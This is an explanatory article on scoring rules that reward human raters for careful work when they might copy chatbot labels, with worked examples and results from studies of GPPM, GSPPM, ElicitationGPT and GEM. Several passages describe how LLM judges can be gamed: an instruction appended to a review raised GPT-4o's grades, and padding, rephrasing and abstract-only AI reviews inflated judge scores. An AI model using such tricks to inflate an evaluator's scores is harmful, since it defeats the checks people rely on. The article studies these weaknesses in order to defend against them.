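| What the two raters do | Score under ordinary correlated agreement | Score when conditioned on the chatbot's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both look and report honestly | 0.18 | 0.115 |
| One is honest, the other copies | 0.18 | 0 |
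| Both copy | 0.50 | 0 |

No rate of pay was enough to discourage this copying under the ordinary rule. Now, about 87 cents a point is enough to compensate a rater for 10 cents' worth of effort, if the peers are honest. Honest raters score lower than before because they no longer get credit for agreement that could have been predicted from the chatbot's labels.

They also earn nothing when their peer is a copier. If 20% of peers copy, honest work earns 0.092 points on average, and if 80% copy, it earns 0.023. Xu and Malkin found that roughly 80% of raters on Mechanical Turk were suspected chatbot users.

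### Copying some answers, or mixing two opinions

Zhang, Pang and colleagues distinguish "naive" cheating from more elaborate kinds. A naive cheater reports her own judgment on some items. On the rest, she reports something that doesn't depend on her judgment, such as a guess or the chatbot's label. In the example, a rater who works on half the items and copies the other half earns 0.058 points, half the honest score. Ordinary correlated agreement would have given her the full 0.18.

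A rater can also combine her own view with the chatbot's label on the same item, for instance by writing "bad" if either is bad. In the example, this also halves her score, because she reports her own view in the "good" group but writes "bad" for every item in the "bad" group.

Mixing can pay, however, if the raters' chatbots pick up something that the collector's labels don't reflect. Suppose they all object to an odd format that appears in 5% of answers and has nothing to do with quality, while the collector's chatbot ignores it:

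| What all the raters do | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Judge carefully and report honestly | 0.115 |
| Write "bad" only for the odd format | 0.095 |
| Judge carefully, but also write "bad" for the odd format | 0.136 |

The raters who mix the two earn the most, although their labels are less accurate than honest ones.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues consider this kind of cheating impractical, and closer to malice than to laziness, because the rater does all the work and then spoils the result. Their reasoning fits raters who want to save effort, but "Carol", the AI trainer who began by asking a chatbot to check her work, also formed a view and then consulted the chatbot because she was afraid of making mistakes. The researchers leave it to future work to separate harmful copying from productive use of an AI assistant.

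### A strict guarantee and a looser one

To rule out every kind of cheating, the mechanism needs the collector's own chatbot labels to capture nearly all the information in the labels raters copy. A copied label must add almost no information about the right answer once the collector's label for that item is known. Two raters' copied labels must also be almost unrelated to each other once both the right answer and the collector's label are known. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that under these conditions no strategy can beat honesty by more than a small margin.

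This requirement is strict. With two possible answers, an error of one percentage point in the relevant probabilities makes the theorem's margin larger than the entire honest score in the worked example. The theorem then gives no guarantee, although the margin is a worst case and actual gains from cheating may be much smaller.

The looser guarantee covers only naive cheating. It requires that, within the groups, two careful raters' labels have more in common than two copied labels do, and more than a copied label and a careful one do. The odd-format example meets this condition, since 0.115 is more than 0.095, so honest rating scores higher than copying there, although mixing scores higher still.

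Both guarantees assume that the collector knows which pairs of answers should count as agreement. If he learns this from the reports, copiers could distort the list of pairs. The researchers prove that this can't raise anyone's score above the score for honest reporting, but their proof requires the strict conditions to hold exactly.

### Which conditions held in real data

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the conditions on two datasets of subjective labels. One has 3,459 social media comments on political news. Five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each comment as hateful or not, offensive or not, and toxic or not. The other has 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers. Two ordinary raters and two experts, all from Prolific, rated each comparison on a five-point scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better".

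The researchers had five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small models from the Gemma, Phi and Mistral families) label every item three times. They used one set of labels as the collector's and the other two as those of raters who copied.

The strict conditions generally failed, even when all three sets came from the same model. A chatbot doesn't always give the same answer twice, so a single label only partly reveals its usual answer. Suppose the chatbot's usual answer is right 80% of the time, but it gives that answer in only 90% of its runs. If the collector and any rater who copies each run it once, two copiers earn 0.115 points, two honest raters earn 0.139, and a copier paired with an honest rater earns 0.052.

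Honesty still scores highest, which is consistent with the looser guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't account for the effort of careful work. To make careful work worth 10 cents more than copying, the collector would have to pay about $1.15 a point if the peers are honest. For everyone to be better off working than copying, he would have to pay about $4.29 a point. In this example he could also run the chatbot many times on each item and group the items by its usual answer, which would bring the copiers' scores back towards zero.

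The looser condition fared much better in the data. The researchers compared two people's labels with two models' labels in 100 combinations of models and label types, always conditioning on the same model as one of the copiers used. The people had more in common in 99 of them. The exception was GPT-4 on the comparisons of AI answers, the task closest to what AI trainers do. The following figures are for GPT-4 as both the copiers' and the collector's model, and give the total difference from chance without halving it, so they are on a scale twice that of the points above:

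| Type of label | Information shared by two GPT-4 copies | Information shared by two people |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 0.029 | 0.165 |
| Offensive or not | 0.092 | 0.151 |
| Toxic or not | 0.104 | 0.199 |
| Which AI answer is better | 0.256 | 0.225 |

If all the raters on the last task had copied from GPT-4, they would have scored higher than honest raters.

A rater who copies from a chatbot is easier to discourage when no one else is copying. Before conditioning, GPT-4's preferences had more in common with people's than two experts' preferences had with each other, so ordinary correlated agreement would have favoured a copier over an expert. After conditioning on another run of GPT-4, the two experts' preferences clearly had more in common with each other than GPT-4's had with people's.

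### Finding copiers in a mixed crowd

The researchers then tested whether they could identify cheaters from the scores. They treated the original labels as honest and replaced a random share of the raters with simulated cheaters of three kinds. Some copied a model's label on every item, some guessed at random in proportion to how common each label was, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0 and 20% of the crowd.

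They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen original rater outscores a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. One of the rival methods was expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique that alternates between estimating the right answers from the labels and estimating each rater's error rate from those answers. With GPT-4 as the copiers' model, the averages were:

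| Type of label | Plain matching | Ordinary correlated agreement | Expectation-maximisation | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive or not | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic or not | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Which AI answer is better | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Conditioning added little to ordinary correlated agreement on the social media comments, but it made a big difference on the AI comparisons, where GPT-4's labels resembled people's most closely. Two GPT-4 copies also had more in common there than two people did, but copiers made up at most a fifth of the simulated crowd, so most of their peers were not copying.

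The conditioned score had the best average, or tied for it, in 15 of the 20 combinations of five models and four label types. Expectation-maximisation was better at finding raters who copied GPT-3.5, Mistral or Phi on the AI comparisons. It also tends to do better when few raters copy, because the copiers then stand out from the majority.

The advantage of conditioning is clearer in unfavourable crowds. For every model and type of label, the conditioned score's success rate was at least 0.71 in about nine out of ten simulated crowds. Each of the other methods fell below 0.45 in about a tenth of the crowds for at least one combination of model and label type. In those crowds, it ranked cheaters above honest raters more often than not. One of these methods is a simpler score that counts agreement between two raters only when their answer differs from the chatbot's. A collector who doesn't know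 what kinds of cheaters he has would therefore be safer with the conditioned score.

But a success rate of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing people on the score alone. Some original raters scored below the average cheater. They may have cheated too, or their items may have been unusually hard, but luck is enough to explain many such cases. Raters of the social media comments judged an average of 73 items each. In the worked example, an honest rater with 73 items would outscore a copier only about 86% of the time if the collector drew one penalty item for each. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other would take about 350 items.

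The collector doesn't need chatbot labels for every item. When 15% of raters copied, chatbot labels for half the items were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one case, and labels for a fifth were sometimes enough. Needing fewer chatbot responses matters less for labels, which are easy to generate, than for long tasks.

### Raters who use another model

All of this depends on the collector having labels close to the ones the raters copied. Suppose two chatbots are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. If the collector conditions on one and all the raters copy the other, each rater earns 0.435 points, almost four times the honest score.

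Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest that a collector who doesn't know which model raters use should calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest. An honest rater earns 0.115 points whichever of the two chatbots the collector conditions on, while a copier earns nothing when the collector conditions on the one she copied. The researchers tested this method with copiers who chose at random between two models, both available to the collector, and it was again the most reliable. The drawback is that the lowest of several noisy scores is more likely to be low by chance, even for honest raters.

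It also can't help with a model that isn't on the collector's list. The prompt may matter too, because in the labelling tests the copiers and the collector gave each model the same one. Real raters would write their own prompts and might add instructions about whose taste to imitate.

The researchers worry less about a crowd in which every cheater uses a different model, because the cheaters' labels would have little in common and existing methods could flag them as outliers. This works if the models agree less with people than people agree with each other. In the example with two chatbots, however, a lone rater who copies the chatbot the collector didn't use earns 0.115 points when scored against an honest peer, the same as an honest rater.

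Newer models may differ less from one another than this example assumes. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared nine language models with human raters on ten questions about social media comments and hate speech. The models agreed with each other more than the people did on nine of the ten. On whether a comment was hate speech, agreement was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among the people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If models now give much the same labels, the collector can discount most of them by conditioning on any one model's labels. But after that, the copied labels could still share more with each other than people's labels do, as they did for GPT-4 on the AI comparisons. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests by Zhang, Pang and colleagues with 2026 models, which are far more capable than the five they used.

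### Models that match or beat the raters

The more accurate the chatbot is, the less a careful rater can add to its labels, and if it is always right, honest work earns nothing. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time and raters are still right 80% of the time, honest work earns only 0.034 points, so the collector has to pay about $2.92 a point to cover 10 cents' worth of effort.

For some tasks, models may already be a better source of labels than crowdworkers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 crowdworkers text-labelling tasks from published research. Models agreed with the original human annotators about as much as those annotators agreed with each other, and more than the crowdworkers did. On such tasks, a crowdworker who secretly copied a model might well bring the dataset closer to the original annotators' labels, and the collector could save money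 by using the model directly.

Conditioning becomes misleading if raters are still paid by this score. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that when models are much better than people, what raters still have in common may no longer be related to the right answer. Suppose the chatbot is always right and a confident tone misleads all raters on the same 20% of items. They then earn 0.32 points each, entirely for sharing the same mistakes, while raters whose mistakes are unrelated earn nothing.

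The researchers intend their method for subjective questions and for tasks where human experts set the standard, but an honest preference that a chatbot can predict earns no more than copying does, which is nothing. In the earlier case, 80% of raters like shorter answers and 20% like longer ones. Suppose the chatbot always picks the shorter answer. A rater who sincerely prefers short answers then submits the same labels as a copier. One who prefers long answers always contradicts the chatbot, so her answer is also the same throughout each group. Both raters earn zero, but the collector still needs their votes to learn how many people like each kind and would have to pay for them in some other way.

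## Paying for written feedback with a language model as predictor

Many AI trainers write criticism as well as choosing labels, and the scoring rules described so far can't score written criticism. Correlated agreement, for example, counts how often each pair of reports occurs on the same item. Two careful critics may object to the same false claim in different words, so almost every pair of written reviews occurs only once, which makes the counts useless for scoring.

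Lu and colleagues used language models to extend the 2005 mechanism to written feedback. The mechanism needs the probability of each possible report from a rater's peer, given the rater's own report. Nobody could list these probabilities for free text, but language models learn to predict text, so they can estimate how probable one review is given another. They would be less useful for one-word reports, because a bare "good" gives little information about what a peer thinks.

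### Scoring a review by how well it predicts another

Lu and colleagues call their basic rule the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM). To score a rater, the collector does the following:

1. He gives a language model her review and asks what a second reviewer would write.
2. He makes the model go through the peer's actual review one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and records the probability it gives to each token.
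3. He adds up the logarithms of these probabilities.

The total is the log score of the model's forecast:

score = ln Pr(peer's review, given the rater's review)

If the rater points out a gap in a proof, the model should give a higher probability to a peer's complaint about the proofs. But a rater who has read only the abstract also earns something, because if her review shows that the paper is about machine learning, the model gives words like "training" a higher probability in her peer's review.

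The second rule, the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM), removes this reward. The collector also shows the model a synopsis, which is easily available information about the item, such as the abstract:

score = ln Pr(peer's review, given the rater's review and the synopsis)

Repeating the abstract now earns nothing, because the abstract is already in the model's input. The collector controls for a chatbot's labels in much the same way when he compares raters only on items to which the chatbot gave the same label.

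### Three levels of effort

In Lu and colleagues' model, a rater can put in high effort, low effort or none. High effort gives her the full signal, low effort gives her only part of it, and no effort gives her nothing.

Suppose that papers are equally likely to be theoretical or experimental, which the abstract reveals, and that a full review states the type of paper and a verdict. As in the first worked example, half the papers are good and two careful verdicts match 68% of the time. If the language model predicts perfectly and the peer is careful and honest, the expected scores are:

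| What the rater does | GPPM | GSPPM |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the paper, reports its type and her verdict | −0.627 | −0.627 |
| Reads the abstract, reports only the type | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Submits an empty review | −1.386 | −0.693 |

Under GPPM, reading the abstract adds 0.693 points, while reading the rest of the paper adds only 0.066. Under GSPPM, reading the abstract adds nothing, and reading the rest still adds 0.066.

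If reading the paper takes 10 cents' worth of effort and reading only the abstract takes 2 cents' worth, GPPM has to pay about $1.21 a point to cover the 8-cent difference. GSPPM has to pay about $1.51 a point, because a rater who reads neither saves the full 10 cents and loses only 0.066 points. So in theory, GSPPM doesn't make careful work cheaper. Lu and colleagues expect its advantages to be practical. Raters can't collect partial pay for repeating the abstract, and words that merely reflect the topic should add less noise to the scores.

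### What the guarantee requires

Real language models don't predict perfectly. Lu and colleagues measure the error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the number of points a forecast loses on average, under the log score, by differing from the true probabilities:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

Here P is the truth and Q is the forecast. The weather forecaster who believed 70% but stated 90% expected a score of −0.765 instead of −0.611, and the difference, 0.154, is the KL divergence.

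Lu and colleagues assume that whatever an honest, careful rater writes, the model's forecast of her peer's review has a KL divergence of at most ε from the truth. If the peer is also careful and honest, the guarantee follows in three steps:

1. A careful, honest rater expects at least the score of a perfect forecast based on her full signal, minus ε.
2. A rater who made a low effort can't expect more than the score of a perfect forecast based on what she knows, whatever she writes, because the log score is proper.
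3. The difference between the two perfect forecasts is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the full signal reveals about the peer's review beyond what the low-effort signal reveals.

Careful work therefore beats low effort by at least the conditional mutual information minus ε, which is 0.066 − ε in the example. If the language model predicted each verdict as if it were unrelated to the other, ε would be 0.066 and the guaranteed margin would be zero.

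Careful and honest work is only an approximate equilibrium, because a careful rater might still gain up to ε points by misreporting. Suppose that when a rater's honest review is mildly critical, her peer will be critical with probability 0.68, but the language model predicts 0.60 from that review and 0.68 only from a harsh one. By exaggerating her criticism, she makes the forecast more accurate and gains 0.014 points. At $1.21 a point, that is less than 2 cents, but it still rewards her for distorting her opinion.

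Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong. Nobody knows the true probabilities of real reviews, so nobody can measure ε directly. Small errors also add up over a long text. An average error of 0.01 points per token comes to 2 points over 200 tokens, which is not much less than some of the differences they measured.

As with labels, raters who all submit a review written by the same chatbot could still outscore careful raters. A synopsis helps only to the extent that it already predicts what the chatbot writes.

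### Two ways to compute the prediction

The token method follows the definition directly. It needs the model's probability for every token of a given text, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models. Lu and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model that they could run themselves.

The judgment method works with any chatbot. The collector asks the chatbot to split the peer's review into separate judgments and score each one from −3 to 3 by how strongly the rater's review contradicts or supports it. A score of 1 means the rater's review makes the judgment about twice as likely, 2 means about four times, and 3 means more than eight times. The collector then adds up the scores.

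In one example, the rater criticised a paper on neural networks for tackling a problem that was already well understood. Her peer made nine judgments. GPT-4 gave a 3 to the judgment that the problem wasn't challenging enough to need a neural network. It gave 0 to three others, including a suggestion for a simpler way of representing part of the problem, because the rater's review hadn't mentioned them. The scores totalled 14.

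Lu and colleagues describe this as a rough estimate. It treats the judgments as independent and counts only those the peer made, because the collector can't list everything the peer might have said. A rater could exploit this by making every common criticism. Some would match her peer's, and the rest would lower her payment only if they contradicted something the peer wrote.

### Removing style before scoring

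Two reviews can resemble each other because they summarise the same paper or their writers have similar styles. To keep these similarities from affecting the score, Lu and colleagues first had a language model rewrite each review as a list of short judgments. For scientific papers, every line began with "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests", and left out details of the paper's content.

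They compared the two versions by replacing human reviews with reviews that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written after receiving the paper. The table shows how many points the average score fell:

| Replacement review | GPPM, original text | GPPM, rewritten text | GSPPM, original text | GSPPM, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| By GPT-4 | −0.5 | 2.9 | 12.9 | 5.4 |

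Differences can't be compared across columns because they aren't on the same scale. On the original text, GPPM didn't distinguish GPT-4's reviews from human ones. After rewriting, the human reviews scored higher. GSPPM separated human from AI reviews even without rewriting, but gave almost the same scores to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers suspect it was responding to the style the two models share. A rater could evade a score that responds to style by asking a chatbot to write differently, as "Alice" said she did.

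Rewriting feedback to leave out details could also remove a careful critic's most valuable contribution, which may be a specific detail such as which claim is false. Lu and colleagues recommend adapting the rewriting to each task. Someone collecting criticism of AI answers would probably want to keep raters' reports of factual errors.

### Tests on scientific and restaurant reviews

Lu and colleagues used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020, when few reviewers could have used a chatbot. They also used about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. From these they drew 500 pairs of ICLR reviews and 1,000 pairs of Yelp reviews, made one review in each pair worse, and measured how far its GPPM score fell. With the token method and rewritten text, the average falls were:

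| Change to the review | ICLR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a review of a different item | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Delete every other sentence | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Delete every other judgment after rewriting | 8.9 | 0.4 |

All six drops in average score were statistically significant. The judgment method also gave the worse reviews lower average scores, but the drop from deleting sentences in Yelp reviews was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

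The researchers also scored the numerical ratings that came with the reviews, using past data to learn how ratings predict each other. When they replaced an ICLR review with one of a different paper, the fall in the text score was about as large as its standard deviation, while the fall in the rating score was only a third of its standard deviation. This supports the idea that text gives an evaluator more information, though a four-point rating is a weak baseline.

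Individual scores were noisy. The score changes roughly followed a bell curve, so their averages and standard deviations imply that deleting half the sentences raised the score of about 37% of ICLR reviews and 47% of Yelp reviews. GPT-4's review outscored the human one about 44% of the time under GPPM and 36% under GSPPM. This noise matters less for motivating raters than for identifying those who copy from GPT-4, because identifying them takes many reviews from each rater. With 30 reviews each, GSPPM would rank a human above GPT-4 about 98% of the time, assuming the scores are independent.

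Nobody in these tests was paid based on the score or tried to raise it. Lu and colleagues assumed that human experts write better reviews than GPT-4. They note that their own work would be largely unnecessary if chatbots wrote better reviews than careful people.

### A test with newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now far behind current models. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tested related scores with Llama 3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Neither is among the strongest models of 2026, and the Llama 3.1 model has only 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama 2 model in the earlier tests.

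The judgment version of GPPM poorly predicts how good people will find an individual text. The rank correlation between its scores and human ratings of quality, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.25 and 0.31 on two sets of student peer reviews. It was below 0.1 on summaries and medical answers.

The researchers didn't test whether the token version of GPPM penalises worse reviews, but they did test GEM, which subtracts a baseline from the token score. The baseline depends only on the peer's text, so a worse review loses exactly as many points under both. On reviews from ICLR 2026, GEM gave significantly lower scores to five of six kinds of worse review. The exception was reviews that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written from the abstract alone.

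GSPPM should penalise that kind of low-effort review, but this study didn't include a version that shows the model the abstract. The comparison was also harder than in 2020, because some of the ICLR 2026 reviewers may have used chatbots themselves.

A new score by the same researchers did penalise the abstract-only reviews, along with the other five kinds. Like the judgment method, it splits the peer's text into separate statements, but it asks the model only whether the rater's text supports each one. It then subtracts the support that the rater's text gives to statements about unrelated items. This subtraction, which is also the idea behind Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for labels, removes the advantage of listing every common criticism. Across all seven datasets, the score penalised the worse text in 34 of 37 tests.

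### Scoring against a trusted review

If the collector has a trusted review of the same item, he doesn't need to rely on another rater. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, score students' reviews of each other's homework against the instructor's review. Instead of asking a language model how probable a text is, they use it to turn texts into answers to simple questions:

1. The model summarises the instructor's reviews of several submissions for the same assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
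2. It records what each instructor review says on each point, and the evaluator calculates how common each answer is.
3. It records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
4. The evaluator compares the student's answers with the instructor's, using a proper scoring rule.

The scoring rule gives more credit for noticing something unusual. Suppose 20% of submissions contain a certain mistake. One rule that Wu and Hartline use, the V-shaped rule, then works as follows:

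| What the student's review says | Score if the mistake is there | Score if it isn't | Average score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake is there | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| The mistake isn't there | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Nothing about it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who checks and reports correctly averages 0.7, while one who guesses averages no more than one who says nothing. Honesty is the best strategy if the model reads the reviews correctly and each student either knows the answer to a question or knows only how common each answer is. Wu and Hartline call the second condition the "know-it-or-not" assumption. It seems reasonable when a proof has an obvious gap, but less so when a rater is 70% sure that a claim is false.

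They also prove that a student who hasn't looked at the submission can't expect to score more than she would by saying "I don't know", even if the language model misreads her review or she tricks it. The model turns whatever she writes into a set of answers, and no set chosen without looking at the submission scores higher on average than "I don't know". By contrast, when Wu and Hartline asked GPT-4 to grade the reviews directly, adding an instruction to the end of each review raised the scores by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee doesn't cover a student who gives the submission to a chatbot and copies its answer, because that answer contains information about the submission.

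### Results on peer grading

Wu and Hartline tested the method with GPT-4 on 628 student reviews from three university classes. They averaged each student's scores over the term and compared the resulting ranking with two others, one by the instructor's scores for the same reviews and one by the students' overall grades. The rank correlations were:

| Class | ElicitationGPT and instructor | Direct GPT-4 score and instructor | ElicitationGPT and overall grade | Instructor and overall grade |
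|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 (23 students) | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Algorithms 2 (24 students) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Mechanism design (12 students) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

In both algorithms classes, GPT-4's direct scores were closer to the instructor's than ElicitationGPT's were. But ElicitationGPT's scores tracked students' overall grades better than the instructor's scores did, even though those grades partly depended on how well students reviewed each other's work. Wu and Hartline take this as a sign that the automatic scores were less noisy.

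The samples are too small to settle this. With 23 students, a measured correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. The scoring rule in the table was also the most consistent of four. It counts only the two topics with the most summary points, which tends to exclude easy remarks about things like length. In the second algorithms class, two of the other rules had correlations of only about 0.3 with the instructor's scores. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, the correlation for the rule in the table fell to 0.18 and 0.11 in the two algorithms classes, mainly because the weaker model summarised the instructor's reviews badly.

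A scoring rule can be proper and still weigh the points very differently from an instructor. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore search among proper rules for the one whose scores are closest to the instructor's. With Gemini 2.5 on the two algorithms classes, this raised the correlation with the instructor's scores from 0.29 to 0.72. These correlations are for individual reviews, which are noisier than term averages, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The tuned rule gave little weight to clarity and more to whether the solution was correct. To tune the rule, the collector needs an instructor's scores for a sample of reviews on each assignment.

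ElicitationGPT suits homework because many students make the same mistakes on the same assignment. In AI training, each prompt may be different, and a false claim in one answer may never appear in another. A collector would have to group similar prompts or use broader questions, such as whether the answer contains a factual error. He would also need a trusted review of every answer he scores this way. GPPM and GSPPM need only a second rater, so he could use them where trusted reviews would be too expensive, but he would then rely on that rater being careful and honest.

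## Testing whether an evaluator can be gamed: GEM against an LLM judge

Someone collecting written feedback could score it by asking a chatbot to grade it. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. This method doesn't require a second rater, but the grades can be easy to inflate even when they match an instructor's fairly well, as Wu and Hartline found with GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues examined this trade-off more closely in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*. They built GEM, an evaluator that works much like GPPM, and compared it with a GPT-4o judge. They tested how well each evaluator's scores matched human grades and whether worthless changes to a review could raise those scores.

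### The gain from reading a review

GEM stands for Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. It takes GPPM's score and subtracts the log probability that the language model gives to the peer's review without seeing the rater's:

GEM = ln Pr(peer's review, given the rater's review) − ln Pr(peer's review)

GEM-S adds a synopsis to both parts, as GSPPM does to its single one:

GEM-S = ln Pr(peer's review, given the rater's review and the synopsis) − ln Pr(peer's review, given the synopsis)

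If the model's probabilities are right, the average of GEM over many items is the mutual information between the two raters' reviews. The average of GEM-S is the information they share beyond the synopsis. In the example from the previous section, where a full review states a paper's type and a verdict, the expected scores are:

| What the rater does | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the paper, reports its type and her verdict | 0.759 | 0.066 |
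| Reads the abstract, reports only the type | 0.693 | 0 |
| Submits an empty review | 0 | 0 |

Under GEM, a rater who reads only the abstract gets 91% of the careful rater's score.

A collector needs the subtraction to measure quality, though it doesn't change raters' incentives. It is especially important for text, because long texts are less probable than short ones. Suppose the model's forecasts lose 2 points per token on average. A peer review of 100 tokens then has a baseline of −200, and one of 300 tokens has a baseline of −600. Under GPPM, a rater whose peer wrote the short review would score about 400 points more than a rater whose peer wrote the long one, almost regardless of what either rater wrote. The subtraction matters less if the collector scores everyone against the same peer reviews, because all raters then have the same baseline.

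In most of the tests, GPT-4o rewrote each review as a list of short judgments, as in Lu and colleagues' method. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then calculated the probabilities.

### What the guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for pairs of raters in which one rater's reports are a noisier version of the other's. Statisticians call this ranking Blackwell order. Rater H ranks above rater L if someone could produce reports like L's from H's reports without looking at the items. For example, a rater who is right 80% of the time ranks above one who is equally able but tosses a coin on half the items, because anyone could replace half of the first rater's reports with coin tosses. A full review also ranks above the same review with every other sentence missing.

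Many pairs of critics can't be ranked. For example, if one critic checks only a paper's proofs and another checks only its experiments, nobody could produce either critic's reports from the other's.

If H does rank above L, then over enough items:

average GEM for H ≥ average GEM for L − ε

As in GPPM's guarantee, ε is an upper limit on the model's forecasting error, which nobody can measure on real reviews. This limit applies only to forecasts from H's reviews, because errors in forecasts from L's reviews only lower L's score. The guarantee also holds when L is a padded or reworded copy of H, so padding or rewording can raise the score by at most ε.

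The guarantee also assumes that the two raters' reviews are independent apart from what they learn from the item, which isn't true if both consult the same chatbot.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the model's probabilities are consistent. The probability of two reviews together should be the same whichever one comes first in the calculation. Over 5,328 pairs, the probabilities calculated in the two orders had a rank correlation of 0.943. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the length of the reviews largely determines both probabilities.

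### Matching human grades

The first test used about 180 reviews that students in a machine learning course had written about 30 project proposals. An instructor had graded each review A, B or C. Xu and colleagues scored each review against the other reviews of the same proposal, and asked the GPT-4o judge to grade reviews for understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. The rank correlations with the instructor's grades were:

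| Evaluator | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 0.537 |
| GEM-S | 0.479 |
| GEM | 0.431 |
| GEM-raw (GEM without the rewriting step) | 0.300 |
| ROUGE-L (an older measure of overlapping words) | −0.244 |

With so few reviews, the gap between the judge and GEM-S could easily be chance. But a larger comparison in August 2026, *Scoring Rules!*, also favoured LLM judges. For that study, three of GEM's four creators and two other researchers tested GEM against four judges: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues report these correlations with human ratings:

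| Type of text | GEM | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Student reviews of homework | 0.460 | 0.462 to 0.539 |
| Student reviews of project proposals | 0.475 | 0.528 to 0.631 |
| Summaries | 0.138 | 0.400 to 0.477 |
| Medical answers | 0.113 | 0.208 to 0.315 |

GEM comes fairly close to the LLM judges on peer reviews, the task its creators had in mind. The judges are clearly better on summaries and medical answers.

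### Taking information out of a review

For the other tests, Xu and colleagues took 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2023, with three human reviews of each. They changed one review and scored it against the other two. Three of the changes removed information, and three altered only the wording or length. The table shows the change in the average score, in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
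|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.290 | −0.401 | −0.409 |
| Delete every other sentence and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.417 | −0.308 | −0.206 |
| Replace it with a review that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstract alone | +0.715 | −0.191 | −0.566 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.187 | −0.058 | −0.046 |
| Have Llama 3.1 rephrase it | +0.104 | −0.107 | −0.114 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.105 | −0.063 | −0.070 |

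The judge was by far the most sensitive to missing sentences, which leave visible gaps. But it gave higher grades to reviews a model wrote from the abstract alone than to reviews by people who had the whole paper. A preference for AI-written prose can explain only part of this, since having a model rephrase a human review raised its grade by less than 0.2.

If scores follow a bell curve, a random abstract-only review would beat a random human one about 69% of the time under the judge, 45% under GEM and 34% under GEM-S. To rank a human reviewer above an abstract-only one 95% of the time, a collector would need about 150 reviews from each under GEM but about 17 under GEM-S, which is the clearest evidence that discounting the abstract helps.

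The refilled reviews reveal a weakness in GEM-S. Filling the gaps restored about half of the points that GEM-S had deducted for them. If GPT-4o knew nothing about the paper beyond the remaining sentences, then by the data processing inequality its additions couldn't contain new information, and the refilled review should score no higher than the one with gaps. On these figures, a rater who writes half a review and lets a chatbot finish it would score about 0.2 standard deviations higher than if she had submitted only her half. Xu and colleagues count this test as a success because they compare the refilled review only with the original.

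### Rephrasing and padding

All three cosmetic changes raised the judge's grades and slightly lowered the GEM and GEM-S scores. The judge's increases are small; adding meaningless sentences would move an average review from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But padding takes a rater almost no effort, and she can do it every time. Xu and colleagues borrowed the idea of padding from an experiment in which human graders also gave padded reviews higher marks.

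A test on Yelp reviews of 300 restaurants gave similar results. Rephrasing raised the judge's grades by 0.300 or 0.453, depending on which model did the rephrasing, but left GEM and GEM-S scores about the same. When the researchers swapped in a review of a different restaurant, the judge's grade fell by only 0.204, compared with 0.516 for GEM.

The reason GEM resists these changes is less clear. The formula may be responsible, or GPT-4o's rewriting may remove padding and stylish phrasing before the formula is applied. GEM-raw, which skips the rewriting, should have settled this. But its published results for the three cosmetic changes are identical, down to the confidence intervals, to those for the three changes that removed information. This is probably a copying error, so the GEM-raw figures can't be used.

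Another experiment suggests that the rewriting matters a lot. When Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-4o for the rewriting, padding raised GEM by 0.138 and Llama's rephrasing raised it by 0.124, about as much as the GPT-4o judge's grades had risen. GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades also fell to 0.274. The tests didn't include a judge that graded the same rewritten lists, which would have been a fairer comparison.

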